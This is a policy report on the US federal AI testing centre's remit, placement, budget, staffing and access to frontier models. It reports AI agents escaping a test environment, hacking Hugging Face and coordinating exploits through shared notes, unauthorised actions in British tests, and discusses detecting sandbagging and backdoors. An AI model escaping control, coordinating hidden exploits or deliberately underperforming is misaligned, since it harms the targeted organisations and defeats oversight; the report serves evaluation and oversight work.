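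Testing for a combination of skills is even harder to assign. Someone might use the model to break into a DNA supplier's computers, switch off the screening of orders and then request a dangerous sequence. A cyber team and a biology team could each test their half of this plan and find the risk tolerable. Hackers and biologists would have to test the whole plan together. TRAINS is the obvious place to assemble such a team, but nothing in the order requires this.

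The model might also do harm that no user asked for. In July two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and carried out 17,600 hacking actions over five days, according to an analysis by Hugging Face, the company they broke into, which Mitchell cites. The order's benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can hack. Whether it will do so unprompted is a separate matter, and neither the order nor the centre's list of duties clearly makes it anyone's job. (Agencies that oversee hospitals, banks and other sectors would normally come in only later, when someone builds a product on the model.)

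The government could close much of this gap without a new agency by naming a lead for each danger. The centre is the best candidate for biology, since it already has the mandate and agreements with developers. The national laboratories could run the classified part. A biological threshold would be harder to write than a cyber one, because testers cannot let a model make a pathogen the way they can let it attack a practice network.

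### Where should the centre sit?

In mid-2026 the centre's place in government was also in question. Transformer describes several proposals in Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law, leave it in NIST for now, and order a study of whether to move it to another Commerce Department office or make it a separate agency within the department. A draft of the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would take it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce. Some members of the House had also discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, War (the administration's name for Defense) or State.

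The argument for moving the centre out of Commerce is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a leading American industry's products. This concern is fair, but the other departments have conflicts too. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and it would be the strongest choice if the centre mainly did nuclear and biological work. But Energy is also promoting AI, through the Genesis Mission. The centre can already call on Energy's laboratories through TRAINS, so moving there would gain less than it seems to.

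The Defense Department would be a worse place for the centre. It wants to use the models, and it has fought Anthropic in court after designating the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use. A developer in that position would hesitate to hand over an unreleased model voluntarily. The move would also put the centre in the same department as the NSA, and the present system lacks an independent check on the NSA's threshold. The State Department's expertise is in diplomacy, which is only a small part of the centre's work.

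Whether to make the centre a separate Commerce agency depends on what Congress wants it to do. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the centre would license and oversee the private organisations that audit AI developers. NIST is a poor place for that job because it writes voluntary standards and companies can talk to it without fear of punishment. A separate agency would protect that relationship. If the centre would only test models and write guidance, the case for separation is much weaker, and the move would take staff time away from testing.

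Moving the centre elsewhere in government might not give it more influence either. It is already part of the Commerce Department, which formally made the decision when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed the centre's director on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

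The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer judges it more influential than the American centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. In reports on their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The institute also has almost six times the centre's funding. The comparison suggests that money and access to decision-makers matter more than the choice of department.

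On this evidence, the centre should stay in NIST unless Congress gives it licensing powers, and the president should add it to the list of those the NSA director must consult. The White House reportedly planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials. They might get a better hearing there, but the centre would have to replace them.

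## What staff and money would it need?

The federal centre had about $15 million to spend in 2026, enough for perhaps thirty people. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre would need up to $84 million a year to do everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan expects of it. These figures differ mostly in how many staff they would pay for. IFP allots only a small share of its estimate to computing, which is probably too little.

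### The centre's budget

Accounts of the current budget differ because some include a loan. Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for the centre in 2026, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, in an agreement that Federal Budget IQ quotes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) uses the $10 million figure. IFP and Transformer get $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for IT projects across government. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, so the centre now has less to spend than it had in the summer, unless it saved some of the money.

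In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the agency asks for $16 million on top of an $11 million base. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST sets itself a target of eight published reports on frontier models in 2027, against four without the increase, rising to twelve a year by 2029. Four extra reports is a modest return on $16 million, though the centre has run many more tests than it has published. (Budget slides by Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give the total as $28 million. The difference seems to be an inflation adjustment for NIST's whole AI programme.)

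The rest of NIST would shrink. Its biotechnology programme, for example, would lose $20.4 million, which is more than the centre would gain.

Congress has not settled any of this. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Gates and Szakal's slides show that the bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, down from $844 million in 2026, so a bigger centre would leave even less for the other laboratories. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November, and the accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on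 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws normally hold agencies to roughly the previous year's rate of spending.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise more money, but the appropriations committees would still have to provide it. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that the bill would authorise $20 million, the most that a House procedural rule allowed. That is $7 million less than the administration requested, and some members had wanted something closer to the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act.

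IFP suggests several ways to fund the centre without going through Congress. NIST could move money from its other laboratories, since its leadership has discretion over roughly 70% of the account that funds them. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, though it suits equipment better than salaries, which recur. Other agencies, such as the Treasury or CISA, could pay the centre to run tests for them. They would pay only for tests they wanted, so the centre would learn which of its work is useful.

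IFP also proposes that Congress create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could support the agency's work. This is riskier, because a foundation that paid for fellowships with money from AI developers would bring back some of the dependence that in-house testing is meant to avoid. Congress could reduce this risk by barring donations from any company whose models the centre tests.

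### How many people work there, and the British comparison

NIST counts 93 posts in its AI programme for 2026, equivalent to 82 full-time staff, and the centre is only one part of that programme. At IFP's cost per person, explained below, $10 million to $15 million would support 22 to 33 people. The actual number could be higher, because other agencies may lend staff and keep paying them.

The centre has also lost staff, ABC News reports, and could lose three more senior officials to the White House. In a team of thirty, three senior people may be most of the staff who understand a particular set of tests.

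Transformer puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times the American centre's and its funding at almost six times. ABC News puts the centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. They also imply that it spends more per member of staff than the centre, perhaps one and a half to two times as much. The difference could reflect better pay, more computing, or grants and contracts for outside researchers.

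The British total is close to IFP's $84 million, but this only weakly supports the estimate, because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as one of its reference points. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of the government budget as the United Kingdom does. That figure is not much use for planning, because testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it, and the American government doesn't need ten times as much testing just because it is ten times as large.

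### What $84 million would buy

IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices, equipment and other running costs, giving about $350,000 per person. It then divides the centre's work into four parts. The headcounts in this table are rough conversions from IFP's dollar figures, not IFP's own numbers.

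| Work | Annual cost | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 148 |

IFP then adds one manager or support worker for every six to ten technical people, which means another 15 to 25 people at a cost of $5 million to $9 million. It adds 10% for other overhead, and then calculates contracts and grants at 10% of the running total and computing at 8%. These steps give a total of $74 million to $79 million. The published $84 million is an upper figure and presumably includes more support staff or some other allowance. Working backwards from $84 million gives about 184 people, so a fully equipped centre would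 have about 165 to 185.

The cheaper version would cost $26 million and have about 57 people. They could run the core tests on new American and foreign models, covering weapons, hacking, Chinese propaganda and backdoors. They could do basic research on how other countries use AI, hold meetings with industry twice a year and send a small team to international standards bodies. They would have little time to help the intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI projects, and none for two things the Action Plan proposes, hackathons and joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

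The 2027 request would fund a centre of about this size. NIST would create 34 posts with the extra $16 million, or about $472,000 a post. That gives some support to IFP's figure of $456,000 per person, which includes overhead, contracts and computing.

The link IFP draws between a centre's budget and the tasks it can take on is weaker. IFP expected that a centre with $26 million would lack the capacity to work AI-specific incident response into industry standards. The centre has since co-written voluntary guidance on incidents in AI training with the NSA and CISA, on a much smaller budget. The guidance is not an industry standard, but it suggests that a small centre can take on more when other agencies share the writing.

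Some of the work may also have moved to the Treasury. IFP's larger budget includes money to help set up a network in which banks, utilities and other infrastructure companies would share reports of AI-enabled attacks. The Treasury's new vulnerability clearinghouse would do part of this.

### Which assumptions matter most

Headcount affects the total cost most, because IFP calculates nearly every other cost as a percentage of staff costs. Ten per cent more staff would add about $8.4 million to the $84 million total, while doubling the computing budget would add $5.7 million.

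The 8% for computing is still the weakest estimate in the model. A centre's computing needs depend on how many models it tests, how many tasks it sets, how many attempts it allows and how long each attempt runs, which have little to do with how many staff it employs. An agent that works on a simulated network for ten hours uses far more computing than one that answers a multiple-choice question, and the tester may need to try several scaffolds to find the one with which the model performs best. The centre also has to buy or rent hardware to run large open-weight models. If computing came to half of staff and overhead costs instead of 8%, the total would rise to about $114 million.

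NIST's request suggests a higher share for non-staff costs. Only 32% of the extra $16 million would go on pay and benefits in 2027, partly because NIST expects the new posts to be empty for a quarter of the year on average. About the same amount, $5.1 million, would go on research contracts and services from outside the government. Another $3.8 million would go on equipment, communications and utilities, and some of that could be for computing.

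IFP's estimate for developing tests depends on its expectation that the tests will last for years, which would free the engineers for other work. If better models make the tests obsolete every year or two, the seventy or so people in that group will be a permanent cost. But the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security could write many of the weapons tests, so the centre would need to employ fewer specialists.

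IFP may also be counting some overhead twice. It bases the multiplier of 1.8 on NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, which should already cover most overhead, and then adds another 10% for overhead. Removing the extra 10% would cut the total by about $7.6 million, more than enough to double the computing budget.

### The mix of skills

NIST lists the 34 new posts by title, which makes it possible to see what kind of centre it has in mind:

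- 14 AI research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists
- 2 senior specialists in cyber offence
- 12 other technical staff, among them computer scientists, data scientists and physical scientists
- 1 standards architect
- 5 programme managers, analysts and support staff

A sensible team for running cyber tests includes machine-learning engineers and people who have broken into networks. The engineers build the scaffolds and keep the test software working, and the people with break-in experience can tell whether a model's attack would succeed against a competent defender.

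The list covers biology less well. The request gives chemical and biological threats as a reason for the money, yet no post has "biologist" in its title. The two physical scientists might cover chemistry. NIST could borrow staff from its biotechnology programme. The request would keep that programme's 150 posts but cut its contracts, grants and supplies. But a specialist in measuring biological materials may never have worked with dangerous viruses, and the centre needs at least a few people who have.

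The list also does not include a statistician by title. Small tests are easy to misread. For example, a model that solves twelve tasks out of twenty is not clearly better than one that solves ten. A statistician can work out in advance how many tasks and attempts the centre needs to detect a difference that matters. The two data scientists may be able to do this, but it would be better to hire someone specifically for the job.

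NIST requests no social scientists or lawyers, though NTIA wanted both. The lack of social scientists, who know how to run studies on people, is more serious because lawyers elsewhere in the Commerce Department can negotiate agreements with developers.

These skills would not cost much to add. Ten statisticians, social scientists and lawyers at $456,000 each would cost about $4.6 million a year, or 5% of IFP's larger budget. Their studies could cost much more, particularly if they needed hundreds of participants.

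### Federal pay

Most federal professionals are paid on the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades of ten steps each. IFP thinks the centre's scientists and engineers need pay at or above the top grade. NIST plans to pay most of the new specialists $143,913 and the more senior ones $169,279, which is less than IFP assumes.

Raising the 31 posts above support level to $195,200 would cost about $1.3 million a year in salary, which is less than the increase NIST plans for equipment. That seems worth doing, but it would not match what frontier developers offer. Senior researchers and team leaders would need more. IFP points to two ways of paying it:

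- **Senior scientific and professional posts**, known by the codes ST and SL, have their own pay range above the General Schedule.
- **The excepted service** covers jobs that agencies can fill outside the usual competitive process. It can make hiring faster, and some excepted posts also allow higher pay.

Executive Order 14409 also helps a little with recruitment. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directed the government's personnel office to expand cybersecurity hiring through the U.S. Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists. The centre would still need money to pay the salaries.

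The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a larger change, a national laboratory for the Commerce Department. Nearly two fifths of the Action Plan's recommendations involve the department, including recruiting leading AI researchers, and the Federation expects it to struggle to carry them out as it is now set up. Contractors run almost all of the Energy Department's national laboratories and employ the scientists there outside the federal pay scale. A Commerce laboratory on the same model could pay more and hire faster, but most of its staff would not be government employees. The centre would still need its own staff to choose the research questions and assess the results.

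### How quickly the centre could grow

Hiring takes time even when the money is available. In 2025 NIST had $51 million for its AI programme but committed only $38 million, and it had 81 AI posts but only 67 full-time equivalents. A federal hiring freeze that year explains some of the shortfall, and the figures cover the whole programme, not just the centre. Even so, NIST would have trouble expanding one small unit from 30 people to 180 in a single year. It would probably rush contracts and have too few staff to check the work.

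A more realistic plan is to grow to about sixty people in 2027 and towards IFP's full figure over the following two or three years. IFP considers the 2028 budget request the administration's best chance to propose the $84 million.

Secondments can fill some gaps in the meantime. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state governments, some nonprofits and federally funded research centres, but not private companies, lend people to a federal agency, normally for up to two years at first. Federal agencies can also lend staff to one another, sometimes without repayment. The centre could borrow a virologist from the National Institutes of Health for the six months it takes to write a set of tests, which may suit both sides better than a permanent job. IFP considers such loans too piecemeal to sustain even its $26 million version. A lender can also recall its staff when an alarming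 model makes them most needed.

### Security clearances

The centre leads unclassified testing, so many of its staff can work without a security clearance. It still needs a cleared group to take part in classified exercises, read intelligence about foreign models and understand the NSA's reasons when it reaches a different conclusion about the same model.

A top-secret clearance requires a background investigation that often takes months, and agencies normally grant one only to US citizens. The citizenship requirement excludes many AI researchers, including many who have worked in the United States for years. If the centre required every recruit to hold a clearance, it would lose some of the best candidates for unclassified jobs. It would do better to keep most posts open to people without clearances, start new staff on unclassified work while their investigations continue, and borrow cleared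 people from the NSA or the Energy laboratories.

But on a split team, an engineer without a security clearance may spend weeks improving a test without knowing that a classified version has already exposed a flaw in it. Someone has to work on both sides and tell colleagues what they can safely know, perhaps only that they should recheck a particular group of tasks.

### Recruits from AI companies

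The people who know most about frontier models often come from the companies that make them, and they may still own shares in those companies. A federal criminal law, section 208 of Title 18, bars government employees from taking part in a specific matter that would affect their finances or those of a spouse or minor child. Testing a former employer's new model would very probably count for an employee who owns its shares. Even for those who own no shares, ethics rules generally bar new employees from working on matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency decides that the government's need for them outweighs the concern.

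In a large regulator, a colleague can take over when a staff member has a conflict of interest. This is much harder in a team of thirty that tests models from a handful of developers. For example, its best specialist in getting models to use hacking tools might be a former OpenAI employee who still holds shares in the company. The specialist couldn't test OpenAI's models, and the agency's lawyers might decide that a test of Anthropic's models could affect the value of those shares too. The specialist could then work freely only on Chinese models.

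Selling the shares solves most of the problem. Government ethics officials can issue a certificate that lets an employee postpone capital gains tax on a required sale. The centre should discuss the sale with candidates before making an offer, because shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Agencies can also grant waivers when the interest is too small to affect someone's judgement, but a waiver for a tester with a large holding would be hard to defend in public.

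The rules also require employees who are negotiating a job with a company to stay out of matters that affect it. When the companies being tested are also the most likely next employers, a few people looking for work at the same time could delay an evaluation. Another law generally prevents a former employer from topping up a federal salary, which rules out the simplest way to make up the difference in pay.

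Complying with the law will not always be enough to keep an appointee in the job. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns began as director. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's antipathy to Anthropic. Candidates who have worked at a frontier developer may reasonably wonder whether they could be removed even after selling their shares.

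### Would AI agents reduce the headcount?

AI agents can already do much of the routine work of testing. They can write test software, start and restart long runs, try different scaffolds and search the results for signs that a model cheated or that a task was faulty. They can also read through a model's written reasoning first, and a person can then check what they found.

The savings would come mainly from employing fewer of the 39 or so people who monitor models and run tests, and fewer of the engineers who build the tests. If agents halved the first group, the centre would save about $9 million a year. But the agents would also use computing, and doubling the computing budget would offset nearly $6 million of that saving.

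Agents would replace less of the other staff's work. Someone still has to choose which dangers to test for, persuade a developer to grant access, explain a result to the Treasury and take responsibility for it. Specialists also have to decide whether the tests measure anything real. An agent might write a thousand virology questions in an afternoon, but a virologist has to find out whether answering them would help anyone make a weapon.

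The centre would also have to decide whose agents to use. An agent built on an American company's model might be evaluating that same model, or a competitor's, and could miss mistakes that it would make itself. When the centre tests a closed model over the internet, the model's developer may already see the private test questions, but an agent from a second company would expose them to that company as well. Running open-weight models on government computers would keep the questions private, but it would require more hardware and the agent would usually be less capable.

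It would therefore be unwise to cut the centre's planned posts in the expectation that agents will fill them. With good agents, a centre of sixty people could probably test many more models, and repeat more of its tests, than it could without them. Staff should spend some of the time this saves rereading a random sample of what the agents have marked as unremarkable.

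## What access to models do government testers need, and how can they get it?

Government testers need more access to a model than its customers have. At a minimum, they need a version with reduced safeguards, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, some of the developer's documents, and about a month to run their tests. American testers depend on voluntary agreements, which can cover unreleased models but can stop being honoured by companies. The European Commission can legally demand access, though mostly after a model has reached the market.

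*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper covers outside evaluators in general, but government laboratories have the same problems. Its main concern is false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

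### Asking the model questions

In the earlier example, a closed model might guide a biology student through advanced laboratory work. With **ordinary queries**, testers type questions and read the answers as any customer would, which shows what the model will readily do for the public. If they can do this before release, the developer still has time to act on a bad result, and the access risks little beyond a leak about an unannounced product.

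If the model refuses every question, however, the testers can't conclude that it lacks the knowledge, because its safeguards may have blocked the wordings they tried. Limits on how many questions a customer can send may also leave them with too small a sample. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, testers who try 500 times have about a 61% chance of never seeing it. They would need about 3,000 attempts to cut that chance to 5%.

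A **version with reduced safeguards** shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, or switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic already sells one model in two forms, described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Testers who saw only Fable could badly underestimate what an attacker could do after getting past its safeguards. They also need to test Fable, because most people will use that version.

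Lending out a model with reduced safeguards is dangerous. A dishonest tester could use it to plan a cyberattack, and the model can also do damage during an honest test. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in British tests that ran with internet access and with important cyber filters turned off.

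Many models also produce **written reasoning**, or a chain of thought, before they answer, which helps testers work out why a model failed. In the biology test, the reasoning might show that the model didn't know the next step, misread the question, or knew the answer and decided to withhold it. Without the reasoning, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Developers have a commercial reason to keep the reasoning private, since a competitor could use it to train a rival model. The reasoning also doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, so an admission that it withheld something is stronger evidence than the absence of one.

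### Changing the model and looking inside it

**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model further on new examples. Testers can use it to find out how much a determined person could improve the model at a dangerous task, or how easily they could remove its refusals. Without it, testers can see how the model responds to their prompts but have a poor basis for estimating the most an attacker could get from it. Fine-tuning access is especially important when customers will be able to fine-tune the model or the developer plans to publish its weights. It also creates a risk for the developer, because the examples testers use to remove safeguards would be useful to a criminal if they leaked.

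At about the same depth of access, a developer can reveal log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next word or piece of a word was according to the model. On a multiple-choice question, testers can read off the chance of a dangerous answer instead of asking the question thousands of times. But Charnock and colleagues warn that someone could use these numbers to work out parts of the model's architecture.

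**Internal activations** are the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. Testers can look for patterns in them that go with lying, or alter them to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. This helps with two questions that are hard to answer from outside: whether a model is deliberately underperforming, and whether it has a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Testers who can only ask questions would have to stumble on the trigger, so they cannot credibly rule a backdoor out. (Activations improve their chances but do not guarantee that they will find it.)

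Giving testers access to a model's internals is riskier for the developer, because a tester with enough internal data might reconstruct parts of the model. The developer can reduce this risk by running the testers' analysis on its own servers or having them work on site. Most of the evidence for methods that use internal access comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying full internal access on a closed model.

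With the **full weights**, the government can run any test on its own computers, as often as it likes, without the developer watching. This matters most for tests with classified questions, which officials cannot send to an ordinary company server. A stored copy would also let testers repeat an old test after the developer has retired the model. But anyone who stole the copy would have the company's main product and could remove its safeguards. For most unclassified work, remote access to the model's internals would give nearly the same evidence, so the government would struggle to justify routinely asking for weights.

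### Documents on training and use

Even a tester with the model's weights would lack some important information. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds that developers can share: the training data, how customers will use the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards.

Testers can use information on training data to judge which dangerous subjects the model has probably learned and whether it has already seen their questions. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain why the model refused a question it seemed unable to answer. Testers also need to know which tools the released product will have, because a model that failed a biology test without web search might pass with it. Without this information, testers can describe the model they tested but can't predict with much confidence how the product will behave.

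A company can share its own test results without giving much detail. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is easy to give, but the evaluator has to take it on trust. Full reports would let testers look for mistakes in the company's methods, but they might also contain dangerous biological details or instructions for defeating a filter.

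Developers also worry that testers who examine several companies' models may carry useful know-how from one company to another, even without copying anything. The concern applies to the federal centre as much as to a private evaluator, particularly if the centre's staff later take jobs in the industry.

### How much access is enough?

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes the one before.

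| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, reduced safeguards, written reasoning, and versions saved during training | Training topics, system prompt, tools, and the design and performance of safeguards | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of the company's test methods | Large jumps in capability |
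| 3 | Activations and other internals, with full access to safety filters | A detailed breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | Cases where a release decision depends on the result |

The first two levels give testers at least 20 business days, and the third gives them more. None of them requires the developer to hand over a copy of the weights.

According to the paper, companies can provide the second level of access today, and it seems the right starting point for a covered frontier model. Such a model is tested to find out what a skilled and persistent attacker could do with it, and that attacker will try more than clever prompts. The third level is largely untested on closed models, so it is worth trying on site with one or two of them before anyone makes it routine.

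Testers who lack one kind of access can only partly make up for it with more of another. Log-probabilities can save time because testers need fewer attempts to get a precise result. But a full description of the training data won't reliably expose a backdoor, and long internal reports are of little use to a team with little time to read them.

### The company agreements

The federal centre's first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024 and covered major models before and after release. The centre has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson saying the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs"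 (memoranda of understanding).

Under these agreements, the centre gets much more than ordinary query access. NIST says that developers "frequently" provide models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the American and British centres several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work and where they are weak. This access already covers part of the second level.

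NIST's announcement of the May agreements does not mention fine-tuning, activations or a minimum period of access. It says developers "frequently" provide models without full safeguards, which means that some developers sometimes provide only a model with its safeguards on. The centre could publish which kinds of access it had for each test without revealing anything a competitor could use, so readers would know how much weight to give each result.

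Voluntary access can also disappear quickly, as UK AISI found in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them. The explanation given was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Politico reported that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the request (cited in Kommersant, 2026, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*).

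The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute's skill and good relations with developers had not protected it from another government's request. The American centre is safer from foreign pressure, but a quarrel between the White House and one developer could interrupt its work just as easily.

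### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

The order provides a second route, for models that meet its classified cyber threshold. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a model "to other trusted partners". The public may get the model later still. Press reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, which leaves out the trusted-partner stage. If the partners had a model for a month before the public did, government testing could begin two months before the public release.

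The American order offers at most 30 days, or 20 to 22 weekdays. That is about the same as the minimum in Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. The European minimum applies to evaluation teams, including outside evaluators, and not specifically to government staff, but it is a useful guide to how long the work takes.

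The White House order makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, safeguards against insider threats, and limits on use. The limits on use may matter most to a developer dealing with the NSA, which also wants models for its own operations. A company willing to lend a model for testing might object strongly to the agency using it to break into foreign networks.

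Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework that puts this into practice, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed on the final version told Axios that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own. If that is right, a developer that volunteers its best model could lose much of the use of it for a month, which is a strong reason not to volunteer.

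Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing this late makes the results more relevant to the finished product, since a model can change a good deal in its last few weeks, but it leaves little time to fix serious problems. The government would do better to ask for an earlier version as well, so that testers can build their scaffolds and discard faulty tasks before the near-final model arrives.

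### How long testers have had

Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days of access.

In a week, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design a new test, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat runs that failed because of a software fault. A week may be enough for a small update to a model they already know well. If the model has new abilities, they may report finding nothing only because they had too little time to look.

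Testers had somewhat longer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 25 June 2026, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. Axios reports that the federal centre then did further testing, and that OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, two weeks after the request became public, though testers may have had access before 25 June.

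OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after the exchange with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Having the developer's engineers on hand probably made those two weeks more productive than remote access alone would have.

Anthropic fared much worse that same June. A source at the company told Axios that the government had worked on pre-release testing of Fable and explicitly approved its release. Officials then telephoned on a Friday afternoon to demand that Anthropic withdraw the model, and export controls followed within about five hours. This is Anthropic's account, and in the OpenAI case a White House official denied that the government grants such approvals at all. Still, a developer could reasonably ask what it gains from cooperating with testers if a good result offers so little protection.

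### Models that companies use only internally

The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to partners, so the period never begins if a company has no plans to release a model. The company's staff and AI agents may still be using that model to write software, do research or test other systems, with access to valuable internal networks.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan relays an account by two OpenAI researchers who traced the breach to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents came to use these notes to share partial exploits and divide up work. A government test shortly before the model's release could have come too late to prevent the breach.

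The centre can test internal models under the present arrangements. It has tested models that remain unreleased, and the order lets developers ask about models still under development. But the developer decides when to approach the centre. A better agreement would base the timing of tests on when a model is first used widely inside the company instead of when it is released. The developer would notify the centre before giving a much more capable model broad access to its own systems, and the centre could ask for an early test. Developers would dislike the delay, so the centre might start with a few days of testing for hacking and attempts to escape controls, and leave the other tests until later.

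### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes weights, the government needs nobody's permission to test the model. NIST's list of evaluations includes DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the federal centre could test without an agreement. It can fine-tune such a model, examine its activations and run it for months.

However, the weights do not come with the documents, so the centre may know little about what a Chinese developer trained its model on or what problems the developer found. If the centre runs the model with too little computing power or unsuitable software, it may underestimate what better-equipped users can do with it.

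The centre's agreements could allow it to test American open-weight models before release. Google and Microsoft both publish some models openly, and NIST has not said that the May agreements cover only closed models. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model under the White House framework. Some also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Letting these developers volunteer for the same tests would address that concern.

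### Testing without exposing secrets

Sometimes a developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the government doesn't want the developer to see its test questions. On 27 March 2026 the centre announced an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this kind of problem. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes research into methods for testing AI when the models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential.

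OpenMined's main software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it, as Executive Gov explains. In a simple version, the owner keeps the information on its own server and a researcher sends the owner a program. The owner checks the program, runs it and returns only the result. A hospital could use PySyft to let NIST count how often a discharge tool leaves out an allergy, without sending NIST any patient records.

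That version protects only the model's owner, who can read the test questions when checking the program. To protect both sides, the parties can use a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. The owner loads an encrypted model, the government loads encrypted questions, and only the agreed results come out. The hardware can also produce a signed record of which software it ran.

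Enclaves are not yet an easy substitute for ordinary access. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general need to handle large computations more efficiently. Even with faster hardware, the government and the developer would have to agree on who may read transcripts of the model's answers and reasoning. Testers often need these transcripts, which can reveal the government's questions to the developer and the developer's methods to the government. The two sides would also need a way to confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the company later releases, perhaps by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights.

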